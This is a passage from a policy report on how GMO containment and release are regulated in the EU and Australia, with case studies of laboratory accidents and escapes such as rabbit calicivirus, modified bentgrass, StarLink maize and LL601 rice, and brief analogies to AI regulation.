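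A warning about a crop is useful only if people can find the crop, so the consent includes a unique identifier for the GMO, and the company must provide control samples if the authority asks for them. Labels or accompanying documents must state that the product contains GMOs. The consent can also require information about where farmers are growing the crop. Since 2003 a separate law, Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003, has governed traceability and labelling.

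Inspectors also need a laboratory test that recognises the plant's DNA. Under the food and feed rules, the applicant supplies the test and an EU reference laboratory checks it. Grain from different farms passes through the same lorries and silos, so some mixing is hard to prevent. Products intended for direct processing therefore need no GMO label for traces of up to 0.9 per cent of an authorised GMO, if those traces are accidental or unavoidable.

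If the company learns of a new risk, it must immediately take protective measures and inform the authority. The authority then has 60 days to report on whether to change or end the consent. The other countries can comment or object, so even an uncontested change could take about six months.

A country that cannot wait can use the safeguard clause to provisionally restrict or ban the GMO on its own territory. It needs detailed grounds for believing that the GMO is a risk, based on new information or a reassessment of existing information. If the risk is severe, the country must take emergency measures, such as stopping sales. It must give its reasons to the Commission and the other countries, and the EU then decides on the ban, normally within 60 days.

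The first consent lasts no more than ten years. For seed, the period can start when the first variety containing the GMO enters an official national catalogue. To renew the consent, a company must apply at least nine months before it expires and send its monitoring results and any new information about risk. The company can keep selling until the authorities decide. Renewals also normally last up to ten years.

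The time limit forces a review, but it does not limit how long the plant stays in the environment. If the consent for the oilseed rape expired, the company would have to stop selling the seed, while plants already established along roadsides could go on reproducing.

### Refusing to grow an approved crop

Since 2015 a member state has been able to keep an approved crop out of its fields without showing that it is dangerous. While an application is under way, the state can ask for the consent to exclude all or part of its territory. The company has 30 days to respond, and if it doesn't, the exclusion takes effect.

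If the company insists on including that territory, or the country made no request, the country can still restrict or ban cultivation later. It needs compelling grounds, such as land use, agricultural policy or the effect on local livelihoods. Public policy cannot be the only ground, and no ground can conflict with the environmental risk assessment. The country must send the draft measure to the Commission and wait 75 days before adopting it.

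This last condition separates the opt-out from the safeguard clause. A country that thinks the assessors got the risk wrong has to use the safeguard clause and produce evidence, while one that accepts the assessment but wants to protect its organic farms from stray pollen can use the opt-out. The opt-out applies only to cultivation, so a country that bans farmers from planting the modified oilseed rape must still allow the sale of approved products made from it.

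### Plants that will leave the release rules

A new law will exempt some gene-edited plants from this system. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the release directive applied to organisms made with newer methods of mutagenesis. A breeder who changed a few letters of a plant's DNA therefore faced the same rules as one who inserted a bacterial gene.

The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on different rules in December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. They adopted the final text, the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), on 17 June 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. It appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation entered into force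 on 16 July 2026, but most of its provisions will not apply until 17 July 2028. The European Commission confirms that the existing GMO rules continue until then.

The regulation covers plants made by two techniques. In targeted mutagenesis, a breeder changes DNA at a chosen place in the genome. In cisgenesis, the breeder inserts genetic material that conventional breeding could also have supplied, from the same species or one that can be crossed with it. The regulation sorts the resulting plants into two categories.

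Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. They are exempt from the GMO rules because legislators consider their risks comparable to those of conventional plants. With targeted mutagenesis, each change may substitute or insert no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or delete any number. The breeder may make at most three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence. With cisgenesis, an insertion may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting combination already exists in the breeding pool. The overall limit is 20 changes per set of chromosomes, so a plant with two sets may have up to 40, and bread wheat, which has six, up to 120.

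The exemption also has a practical reason. If an edited plant has the same DNA as a conventionally bred one, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so an inspector cannot enforce separate rules by testing the harvest.

A plant does not qualify for category 1 if the breeder intended it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. The company's oilseed rape stays under the existing rules anyway, because it carries a bacterial gene. If the company instead achieved the same tolerance by editing a few letters of the plant's own DNA, the change might be small enough for category 1, but the plant would still go into category 2, where it would need a risk assessment and consent.

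The European Union's reason, given in the preamble, is that careless use of herbicide-tolerant plants can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a good argument for regulating the trait, but it applies equally to conventionally bred tolerant crops, which the regulation does not cover. The breeder's technique still determines whether the regulation applies, so The Brussels Times is only partly right to describe the new rules as based on the plant's characteristics and not on the process used to make it.

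Officials must confirm that a plant belongs in category 1. Before a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the breeder's evidence, and the Commission or another country can object. If the breeder skips EU trials and goes straight to market, EFSA checks the evidence and the Commission decides. In either case, officials check whether the plant meets the criteria but do not assess its risks.

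The main weakness of the exemption is that it relies on the number of altered DNA letters. That number shows how closely a plant resembles what breeding could produce, but it is a poor guide to how the plant will behave in a field, where a very small change can matter a great deal. Supporters of the exemption can reply that the same is true of conventional breeding, which produces new varieties without any GMO risk assessment.

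Most GMO rules still apply to category 2 plants, with some concessions. An authority can waive monitoring if the applicant justifies the waiver, and after the first renewal, consent normally has no end date. For food and feed applications, EFSA has six months to give its opinion, or longer if it needs more information.

Category 1 plants will appear in a public database, and their seed must carry the label "NGT-1". Organic farmers cannot use them. The plants' offspring from conventional breeding keep the same status without another check. The plants will have no GMO monitoring plan and no consent that authorities could withdraw, so if one causes harm, authorities will have to rely on the laws for conventional crops, including those on seed, food safety and environmental liability.

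## Where does containment end and release begin?

In EU law, intentionally introducing a modified organism into the environment is a deliberate release if the operator uses no "specific containment measures". An air lock is plainly such a measure, but many activities are harder to classify, such as a seed company covering its field with a net or a hospital giving a modified virus to a patient who then goes home. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, raise a different difficulty. Even excellent barriers may not be enough, because a handful of escaped animals could have the same effect as a planned release.

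### Fields with fences

Suppose the company with the herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape fences its plot, clears a strip of bare ground around it and covers the flowering plants with netting. These measures keep out some animals and reduce the amount of pollen that escapes. The 1990 release directive gave "physical barriers" as an example of containment, so under that wording the company might have argued that the plot was contained. That argument is harder to make now, because the European Union's current definition also requires the measures to "provide a high level of safety for the general population and the environment", and the netting still lets some pollen through.

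The definition sets no threshold for a "high level of safety", so people could dispute whether a very well-sealed plot counts as contained. But authorities have a good reason to read "containment" narrowly. The EU contained-use directive covers only micro-organisms, so a plot of GM plants that counted as contained would need no EU permit, and only national law would apply.

Australia has a separate category for these trials, the "limited and controlled release". The Australian Department of Health's *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026), a consultation paper on new rules, explains that limits apply to the trial itself, such as its size, location, duration and staff. Controls restrict how far the organism and its genes can spread or persist, and cover disposal. A two-season trial of modified wheat on one hectare is limited. To make it controlled as well, staff might plant the wheat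 a set distance from other wheat and check the ground for new seedlings after harvest. The trial is still a release, but the regulator can regulate it less strictly than a commercial planting.

### Patients who go home

In one common kind of gene therapy, a doctor gives the patient a virus that carries a working gene into the patient's cells. The manufacturer has usually disabled the virus so it cannot reproduce. Hospital pharmacy staff can keep it in a locked freezer and prepare doses in a safety cabinet, much as a laboratory would. After treatment, the patient may shed traces of the virus in saliva or urine, at home as well as in hospital.

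EU countries have disagreed for decades about which directive applies to clinical trials of GMOs. Perseus' *Analysis of the applicability of the contained use legislation for clinical trials* (2006) reports that some countries began treating trials of modified micro-organisms as deliberate releases in 1997, while others treated them as contained use and some varied by type of trial. Ireland now regulates the GMO aspects of such trials as releases, according to the Irish EPA's *Notification requirements for clinical trials involving human medicinal products*. Germany's regulator for vaccines and biological medicines, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, also refers to the release directive when it explains how trial details reach the EU's public register, in *Clinical Trial Authorisations with genetically modified Organisms (GMO)*. In Austria, hospitals must follow rules for closed systems when they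 store, handle and dispose of the product, according to the medicines authority BASG's guide, *Clinical Trials with Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)*.

The choice affects how soon the trial can start. If a country treats the trial as a release, the sponsor must wait for a public consultation and written consent. If another country treats the same trial as class 2 contained use, a hospital that has already notified its premises for that class may be able to start on the day it notifies the project. In a summary of national reports published by EU Monitor, Bulgaria, Italy and Sweden described the distinction as complex for clinical trials, and Spain complained that differing interpretations cause difficulties for authorities and companies.

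In its guidance on these medicines, the European Commission (2019) leaves the authorisation of trials to the member states and says that either directive, or both, may apply to a trial. Applying both is reasonable, since the virus can be contained in the pharmacy but not once it is in the patient, but it means two sets of paperwork. The release directive offers a way to avoid this duplication by exempting medicines from its field-trial procedure if other EU legislation authorises their release. That legislation must cover environmental risk, however, and according to the Commission, the law on clinical trials does not specifically address it.

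A proposal from December 2025 would remove the problem for some treatments. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a draft regulation intended mainly to speed up health biotechnology, is part of a package that would also amend the release rules. The law firm Sidley (2025) reports that the proposal would exempt clearly defined categories of experimental advanced therapies, which include gene therapies, from the GMO environmental risk assessment if they pose little or no risk. Trials of those therapies could go ahead without anyone deciding whether treating a patient counts as a release. A therapy based on a virus that can still reproduce would probably not qualify, so the question would remain for the cases where the answer matters most.

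The Commission argues for faster approval because the EU takes an average of 113 days to authorise a multinational trial, while most competing regions decide within 60. But those figures cover trials of all medicines and do not show how much of the delay comes from GMO rules. The Commission considered the matter politically urgent, so it did not carry out a full impact assessment and instead promised a staff paper with the evidence.

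The proposal is not yet law. In June 2026, health ministers agreed the Council's position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*. The directive would update rules on modified micro-organisms, among other things, and the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* (2026).

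### Sales that are not market releases

A company that breeds modified mice for research may sell thousands of them to universities. In ordinary language it has put a product on the market. The European Union, however, excludes three kinds of supply from its definition of placing on the market:

- modified micro-organisms supplied for work regulated as contained use, including those supplied to culture collections, which store strains and send them to laboratories
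- other GMOs, such as the mice, supplied only for use under "appropriate stringent containment measures" based on the same principles
- GMOs supplied only for releases that comply with the field-trial rules, such as seed for a trial plot.

In each case, the recipient's use determines whether the supplier needs a marketing consent. The mouse breeder does not need one if every customer keeps the animals under suitable containment, but it would need one to sell the same mice as pets. The exclusion for contained use works because a laboratory that receives a modified bacterium has the same duties as if it had made the strain itself.

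The arrangement is weaker for animals and plants, because no EU contained-use directive applies to the recipient and the supplier has to rely on national rules. The definition also does not state how a supplier should check a customer's facilities. A strain can pass between many holders and remain legally contained, provided that each holder keeps to the conditions. A developer that gives an AI model only to approved users similarly relies on each user keeping to the conditions.

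### How a gene drive spreads

An animal that reproduces sexually has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes a given copy to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. Researchers usually build one with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The drive includes the gene for the cutting enzyme and a guide that directs the enzyme to the matching chromosome from the other parent. When the enzyme cuts that chromosome, the cell can repair the break by copying the intact one, including the drive. The animal then has two copies of the drive in the cells that make its eggs or sperm, so nearly all its offspring inherit it, and the process repeats in them.

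Suppose ten laboratory mosquitoes, each with two copies of a drive, join 990 wild ones. The drive now makes up 1 per cent of the copies of that gene. Let *p* be the drive's share of the copies and *d* the chance that an animal with one copy passes it on. If mating is random and the drive neither helps nor harms its carriers, the share in the next generation is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*. The first term comes from animals with two copies and the second from animals with one. For an ordinary gene, *d* is 0.5 and the share stays at *p*.

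| Generation | Ordinary gene (*d* = 0.5) | Drive passed on 90% of the time | Drive passed on every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 28% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 65% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | 94% | over 99% |

A larger wild population gives less protection than one might expect. While the drive is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, and the formula reduces to roughly 2*dp*. At 90 per cent inheritance, the drive's share grows 1.8-fold each generation. If the same ten mosquitoes joined a population a hundred times larger, the drive would start at 0.01 per cent and need about eight more generations to reach any given share. The number of mosquitoes that escape mainly affects the timing, although if only a few escape, there is a fair chance that they die before they breed.

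A gene drive can spread even when it harms the animals that carry it. If 90 per cent of a carrier's offspring inherited a rare drive, instead of the usual 50 per cent, the drive would become 1.8 times as common each generation. If carriers also had a third fewer offspring, it would still become 1.2 times as common. Biased inheritance can therefore outweigh the burden of carrying a foreign gene. In the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health had counted on that burden to make most modified bacteria die out.

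The example leaves out resistance. Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends and changes a few letters of DNA, so the enzyme no longer recognises the site. Animals with the altered sequence are immune to the drive, and if the drive is harmful they will outbreed the others. Some researchers thought resistance would prevent drives from invading wild populations. In 2018, Charleston Noble and colleagues tested that idea in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*, using mathematical models based on data from laboratory experiments. In their models, resistance stopped a drive from taking over a large population completely, but only after the drive had spread widely. Releasing a small number of animals was often enough for the drive to invade the local population and then neighbouring ones, even when very few animals migrated between them.

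Those results come from models of drives that alter a population, and a real population could behave differently. They still pose a problem for the step-by-step principle, under which a small release comes before a large one. Researchers can learn from a small plot of oilseed rape while most of the countryside is still free of the crop. But a small release of a drive that spreads by itself may become a large one after a year or two, and by then researchers might be unable to act on what they had learned.

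### Barriers for gene drives

If an escape could amount to a full release, most of the safety has to come from the laboratory. In 2015, Omar Akbari and colleagues proposed in *Science* that researchers combine several kinds of confinement wherever possible. Physical confinement means using barriers such as nested containers. Ecological confinement means working where the animal could not survive or find a mate outdoors, such as keeping a tropical mosquito in a cold country. Reproductive confinement means using a laboratory strain that cannot breed with wild animals.

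The fourth kind, molecular confinement, alters the drive itself. In a split drive, researchers put the gene for the cutting enzyme and the guide in different places in the genome, so that only one of them benefits from biased inheritance. The other is inherited at the ordinary rate, and as the two separate over the generations, the drive loses its ability to spread. Researchers can also aim the drive at an artificial DNA sequence that no wild animal has. Unlike an air lock, either method still works after someone has left a door open. The advice to combine safeguards makes sense because one human error can defeat several physical barriers at once but is unlikely to also restore a split drive's ability to spread.

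*Gene Drives on the Horizon*, a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, set out a phased pathway from preparation and laboratory research through field research to staged releases, with surveillance afterwards. The Academies concluded that there was too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms, but that the potential benefits justified laboratory work and highly controlled field trials. Noble and colleagues replied that even a contained trial could lead to unintended spread.

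A trial with a split drive really would be a smaller step, because the drive should fade from the population. But it would test a different organism from the one researchers eventually want to release. It could show how far mosquitoes fly and whether they find mates, but it would reveal much less about what a drive does after fifty generations.

EU law fits gene drives badly at both the containment and release stages. The contained-use directive does not cover insects, so the laboratory work for which barriers matter most falls under national law. An accidental escape does not count as a deliberate release either. If somebody releases a GMO without authorisation, the country concerned must take the measures needed to end the release, start remedial action if needed, and inform the public and other countries. Once a gene drive has become established, informing them may be the only one of these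 duties the country can carry out.

### Votes on gene drives

A gene drive could cross borders without anyone shipping it, so one country's consent to a release may affect its neighbours. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have discussed the problem for a decade without banning releases. In 2014 they urged governments to take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology. They repeated the call in their 2016 decision, *Synthetic biology*, and noted that it could also apply to some organisms with gene drives. In a further decision in 2018, they recognised possible harmful effects and called for research and analysis "before these organisms are considered for release", to support case-by-case risk assessment.

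In November 2024, at their conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties welcomed new guidance on assessing the risks of gene-drive organisms, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which approved of the outcome. The guidance is voluntary. In August 2026 the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the technology, described a draft decision from the wider talks on synthetic biology as still "heavily bracketed", meaning that much of its wording was in dispute. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the parties adopted decisions on both synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms at their October 2026 conference in Armenia.

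The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, came much closer to asking for a halt. At its congress in October 2025, a proposed "precautionary pause" on releasing modified organisms into the wild failed by a single vote, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Members then adopted a policy of evaluating each case separately, with 88 per cent in favour. That figure overstates the agreement, since many members who wanted a pause presumably preferred case-by-case evaluation to no policy.

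Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, who voted against the pause, argued that it would block tools that could protect people and wildlife. More than 100 scientists and policy experts replied in an open letter that no robust framework exists to guarantee that releases would cause no ecological harm. No framework could guarantee that for any release, but their point is stronger for gene drives than for most organisms because a regulator that assesses a gene drive wrongly may be unable to correct the mistake.

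### Australia's single prohibition

The European Union regulates contained use and deliberate release separately, whereas Australia starts from a general ban. Its Gene Technology Act 2000, which some writers have proposed as a model for AI law, bans any "dealing" with a GMO, such as growing or importing it, unless the dealing fits an authorised route. The lowest-risk work is exempt. "Notifiable low risk dealings" must be checked by an institution's own biosafety committee and notified to the Gene Technology Regulator, an independent official. Other dealings need a licence, unless the Regulator has placed them on a register of minimal-risk uses or a minister has approved them in an emergency. The ban covers a modified mosquito in a laboratory from the start, so a gap between two laws cannot leave it unregulated.

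Licences come in two types, one for dealings that involve intentional release into the environment and one for dealings that do not. The Regulator prepares a risk assessment and management plan for both, but must consult the public only on releases.

The government now wants to abolish that division. The Australian Department of Health's *Draft Gene Technology Amendment Bill*, a consultation paper from 2024, explains that the two licence types suited early applications, which were mostly for laboratory research or modified crops. They did not suit later uses, especially clinical trials. The department concluded that intentional release is "no longer the most appropriate primary risk consideration" for every licence. The main routes under the proposed system, known as risk-tiering, would be as follows.

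| Route | Examples | Before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Novel or high-risk organisms; all gene drives | The Regulator assesses the case and sets conditions |
| Permit | Field trials of familiar crops; some clinical trials | The Regulator checks that the applicant is suitable; standard conditions apply |
| Notifiable, in advance | Supply of approved veterinary vaccines; imports of bulk grain for processing | The operator notifies the Regulator |
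| Notifiable, afterwards | Low-risk laboratory work | The institution's biosafety committee assesses the work |
| Non-notifiable | The lowest-risk work, most of it contained | The operator checks that the work qualifies |

The difference from Europe is clearest in gene therapy. A clinical trial could go ahead under a permit if Australia's Gene Technology Regulator had authorised that type of virus for an earlier trial, the virus could not reproduce and the modification did not make it more harmful. Staff would have to give the treatment in a clinical setting, but nobody would have to decide whether the patient going home counted as a release. The medicines regulator already examines the risks to the patient, so the Gene Technology Regulator would not have to.

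The Australian Department of Health proposes to require a licence for every dealing with gene drives, however good the containment. It would define gene drives by their effect, as modifications that make offspring more likely to inherit a particular DNA sequence. The Regulator would have 400 business days, or more than a year and a half, to decide on a release. For other licences that need full public consultation, it would have 200 business days, or 150 if the release is limited and controlled. The EU's limit for a field trial is 90 days.

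Containment would still matter a great deal under the new system. The department proposes public consultation when an organism or trait is new, but not if the work is contained or the product is a therapy. Most non-notifiable work would also be contained. But the bill would stop making containment the first and main question for every licence. The Regulator would instead have to define many classes of organism and activity, and keep the definitions up to date.

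CropLife Australia (2026), which represents the pesticide and crop biotechnology industry, objects to that complexity and fears that the rules could cover low-risk organisms without a clear reason. The number of main routes would hardly change, since the register and emergency approvals would stay. But the permit route alone would have four classes, each with its own exclusions and conditions, so a small laboratory might well need help to find the right class.

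The Australian Department of Health's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) reports that most of the 50 submissions to the 2026 consultation supported the main proposals. Several asked for more clarity about clinical uses and the transition to the new system. According to the department's gene technology website, officials had not finished drafting the bill by June 2026, and it still needed approval from federal, state and territory ministers before it could go to Parliament. The new system would start 12 months after Parliament passed the bill, so even if the bill passed before the end of 2026, the system would start ten years after the review that led to it began. To avoid such delays, the department proposes leaving technical details to rules that the Regulator can change without a new Act.

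## Have containment and release permits worked?

Laboratories in the European Union have reported few accidents with modified micro-organisms, and the summaries of those reports mention only four workers who were infected or fell ill. The record for releases is more mixed. Health authorities have not traced any illness to a modified crop, but modified plants have turned up where nobody had permission to grow or sell them, and one mistake of this kind cost the company responsible $750 million. Another drawback is that very few modified crops have reached Europe's fields under its strict release rules.

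### Accidents in laboratories

EU governments report to the European Commission every few years on their experience with the contained-use directive, and the Commission publishes a summary. The table combines the summaries from 2012, 2016 (*Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC*), 2021, 2023 and 2026.

| Period | Events that countries reported | Workers infected or ill |
|---|---|---|
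| 2006–2009 | Netherlands 9, UK 7, Finland 1, Ireland 1 | 1 (Finland) |
| 2009–2014 | Netherlands 13, UK 8, Slovakia 3, Sweden 1, Finland "few" | 1 (Sweden) |
| 2014–2018 | Germany 4, Belgium 1, UK 1, Finland "few", Netherlands "several" | 2 (Germany, UK) |
| 2019–2021 | No accidents; some minor incidents | None reported |
| 2022–2024 | No accidents; some minor incidents | None reported |

Many of the events were ordinary laboratory mishaps. Needles slipped, pumps and centrifuges failed, and in Britain somebody dropped a box of 36 plates of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. In Germany a faulty fermenter discharged a large amount of cell culture, but the culture was in class 1, the lowest of the four risk classes.

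In the Swedish case, a doctoral student was trying to inject a mouse in the tail when she pricked her own finger with a syringe of modified vaccinia virus, a relative of smallpox that doctors have used as a vaccine. A blister appeared after nine days, and by the eleventh day her finger was swollen and she had a fever. She recovered without treatment. A few years later, a British worker caught a modified vaccinia virus in the same way. Investigators found an inadequate risk assessment, poor training in the use of needles and a delay in telling the people who needed to know.

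Air locks and filters protect people outside the room, so they don't prevent needle injuries to the workers inside. That may be why all four known cases were laboratory workers. None of the summaries describes an infection in the wider population or damage to the environment.

### How complete is the count?

The differences between countries in reported accidents probably reflect reporting habits as much as safety. The European Commission's *Details from individual Member States on their experience with Directive 2009/41* (2016) records about 15,000 notifications for 2009 to 2014, although some countries included amendments and others did not. British laboratories made 689 notifications in classes 2 to 4 and reported eight accidents, all in classes 2 and 3. German laboratories made 2,375 notifications in those classes and French laboratories about 1,650. At the British rate, Germany would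 have had about 28 accidents and France about 19, but both reported none. German and French staff may have been more careful, but it is hard to believe that neither country had a single needlestick injury in five years.

Only a "significant" release counts as an accident, and the European Commission acknowledged in 2021 that countries draw the line between accidents and lesser incidents differently. The authorities decided that four of the twelve British reports from 2009 to 2014 did not meet the definition. Slovakia, by contrast, reported three accidents for two fires, one of which had spread between two institutes in the same building. Neither fire released any modified organisms.

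Some incidents are never reported to the authorities. For example, nobody told the regulator about a fire in a biological waste store in Brussels. Inspectors cannot be relied on to find every such case, because the share of premises they visited in 2019 to 2021 ranged from 6 per cent in one country to 100 per cent in another.

The fall to zero after 2018 also overstates the improvement. The United Kingdom, which had reported accidents in all three earlier periods, had left the EU. Governments that knew of minor incidents in 2019 to 2021, most due to human error, did not report them to the Commission because the incidents had caused no harm. AI regulators would have the same difficulty if they let each developer decide which failures to report.

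In 2026 the European Commission said the absence of accidents suggested "a high level of containment and biosafety oversight". That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check because the Commission does not publish the national reports it summarised.

### Do the rules deserve the credit?

Even a complete count of accidents would not show how many the rules had prevented, because no similar group of laboratories works without them. Most of the work was in classes 1 and 2, where a leak would probably do little harm anyway. Some of the fears that led to the Asilomar conference have so far proved excessive, since these reports describe nothing like an epidemic caused by an altered gut bacterium. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health expected most modified bacteria to die out. The reports are consistent with that but do not prove it, because laboratories also took precautions.

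Near misses are better evidence, because they show what happened when one barrier failed. Dutch authorities described thirteen for 2009 to 2014. In one, a tube of modified *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes a cause of meningitis, broke inside a centrifuge. Staff kept the rotor closed and took it to a laboratory with stronger containment to clean it. Doctors monitored the people who might have breathed in the bacteria and found no illness. In another, a collision in a corridor broke the outer container around some waste, but the dishes and tubes inside stayed shut. Engineers also found a ventilation fault that could have sent unfiltered air from a level 3 laboratory into a level 2 laboratory during a power cut. Staff had done all the level 3 work inside safety cabinets, so there was probably nothing in the air to escape.

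In each of these cases a second barrier worked, which is a good argument for requiring more than one. Luck also helped. One researcher treated cells infected with a modified SARS virus with a chemical that should have killed the virus, then handled them as harmless. The chemical turned out to be old, and only later tests showed that it still worked.

### The virus that left Wardang Island

The best-known escape of an organism under study for release involved a natural virus, not a genetically modified one. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing rabbit calicivirus in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to find out whether it could safely control wild rabbits, which strip grazing land and crowd out native animals. The virus spread beyond the pens and reached the mainland that October, probably on flying insects.

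Containment failed when the virus reached the mainland before the government had finished deciding whether to release it there. Within weeks it was killing rabbits hundreds of kilometres inland, and recalling it was never realistic. In 1996 the Australian authorities approved it as a control agent, and officials began releasing it deliberately across the country. Rabbit numbers fell sharply in many dry areas, as its supporters had wanted.

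A rule triggered by genetic modification would not have covered the experiment. The designers had fences and several kilometres of sea to keep the rabbits from the mainland, which were sensible precautions for rabbits but poor barriers against flies.

### The grass that outlived its trial

Creeping bentgrass is a fine turf grass. Scotts, a lawn-care company, and Monsanto modified it to survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, so that golf courses could kill weeds without killing the turf. It was difficult to test outdoors. Bentgrass lives for years and spreads by shoots as well as seed, and wind, water and birds easily carry its tiny seeds, according to *Escaped GMO Grass Threatens Oregon* (2017) by the Cornucopia Institute, which campaigns for organic farming.

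In 2002 growers planted fields of genetically modified grass in central Oregon, inside a control area meant to keep it away from other grass-seed crops. They removed the fields after the 2003 harvest. By then windstorms had blown seed as far as 13 miles (21 kilometres), some of it into a national grassland, according to Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose*. In 2004 Lidia Watrud and colleagues, most of them at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reported that the grass's pollen had fertilised test plants up to 21 kilometres away, although most of the crosses they found were within about two kilometres.

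Researchers then checked whether the gene was persisting. They collected seed from ordinary grasses in the area, grew it and sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization* reports the results for four years:

| Year of seed | Seedlings sprayed | Resistant seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 15,963 | 58 |
| 2004 | 206,971 | 66 |
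| 2005 | 44,257 | 16 |
| 2006 | 104,832 | 6 |

The original fields had been cleared before the grass flowered in 2004, so the later pollen almost certainly came from plants that had escaped or survived. Some of the resistant seedlings grew from the seed of redtop, a related species, so the gene had crossed into another grass. The share of resistant seedlings fell over the four years, but the mix of species in the samples also changed, so the fall does not prove the gene was dying out.

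In 2007 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) fined Scotts $500,000 and made it responsible for eradicating the grass. Three years later, landowners on the other side of the state found it growing in great mats in Malheur County's irrigation system. It had probably come from seed fields across the Snake River in Idaho, though nobody is sure how or when. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* describes the result as a nuisance for farmers, not the catastrophe some campaigners had predicted. The grass traps sediment and slows the water. Farmers also worried that foreign buyers might reject hay containing traces of it, according to *Where uncertainty grows* in the Blue Mountain Eagle, a local newspaper.

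The modification made the clean-up harder because glyphosate would not kill the grass. Scotts was still working with university researchers to find weedkillers that would work in and around water. Spraying glyphosate nearby might even help the grass. *Annual Glyphosate Treatments Alter Growth of Unaffected Bentgrass (Agrostis) Weeds* reports an experiment in which researchers mimicked the resistance in ordinary bentgrass. The plants produced more shoots and flowers in sprayed plots, probably because the glyphosate had killed neighbouring plants. So whether the added gene helped the grass depended on what people sprayed.

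The researchers did not use the modified grass, partly because they would have needed the company's approval and partly because letting it flower could have spread the gene further. A regulator that wants independent evidence after an escape may therefore need to secure access to the organism before approving the trial.

Scotts eventually agreed not to sell the grass. USDA then deregulated it because it judged the grass unlikely to pose a plant pest risk, according to FERN's *USDA deregulates GE bentgrass that escaped field trials*. That test largely excluded clogged ditches and lost exports. Scotts' duties would end after another ten years, and for the last seven it would only have to run a website with advice on controlling the grass, according to Total Landscape Care's *Genetically modified grass appears likely to keep spreading*.

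People still disagree about how well the clean-up went. Scotts claimed significant progress, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Scotts reports ‘significant progress’ in eliminating GE bentgrass* (2017). In the Center for Biological Diversity's *USDA Grants Final Approval for Invasive GE Grass*, opponents of the USDA's approval said the grass was spreading "unchecked". Both sides had an interest in the answer. The trial lasted about a year, and the grass was still growing wild more than a decade later.

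### Maize in the wrong food

StarLink maize was a different kind of failure, because farmers had permission to grow it. Aventis CropScience had added a bacterial protein to the maize that killed insect pests. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. The protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, so the agency could not rule out allergic reactions.

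The approval relied on farmers, grain stores and mills to keep StarLink apart from other yellow maize that looked the same, but they failed to do so. In September 2000 campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, even though farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 per cent of US maize land. Inspectors soon found StarLink in exports to Japan too.

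The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people whose symptoms might have been allergic and found no evidence that the protein was responsible, although some scientists questioned the blood test's sensitivity. Aventis withdrew the maize from sale. In 2003, Aventis and a seed company agreed to pay farmers about $110 million for lost sales and lower prices. The Environmental Protection Agency stopped approving crops only for feed if they might enter the food supply.

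The mistake here was to make safety depend on thousands of businesses keeping types of maize separate, when many of them had little reason to care which maize they were handling. The case did not involve the failure of a barrier around a field.

### Rice that nobody had approved

LL601 was a rice that tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate. Aventis CropScience tested it in fields until 2001 and never applied to sell it. Bayer bought the company in 2002. In August 2006 USDA announced that traces of LL601 had turned up in ordinary American long-grain rice, five years after the trials had ended.

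Rice mostly fertilises itself, so its pollen spreads less freely than bentgrass pollen. The contamination had got into the seed stock of a popular variety, Cheniere, and seed growers had then multiplied it with the rest of the stock. USDA investigated for more than a year but could not establish whether stray pollen or a seed mix-up had caused it. That is a serious weakness in a permit system, because nobody can tell which precaution to strengthen without knowing which one failed.

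Nobody reported illness, and USDA deregulated LL601 within months, partly because it had already approved similar rice with the same protein. Farmers still lost money when Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests, and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 growers.

Removing StarLink and LL601 was expensive but largely worked. By 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency considered StarLink too rare in food for further testing to be useful. People have to sow maize each year, and cultivated rice largely depends on them too, so seed companies can get rid of an unwanted variety by withdrawing its seed. Bentgrass and calicivirus reproduced without human help. Recall depends less on how far an organism first travels than on whether it can sustain itself there.

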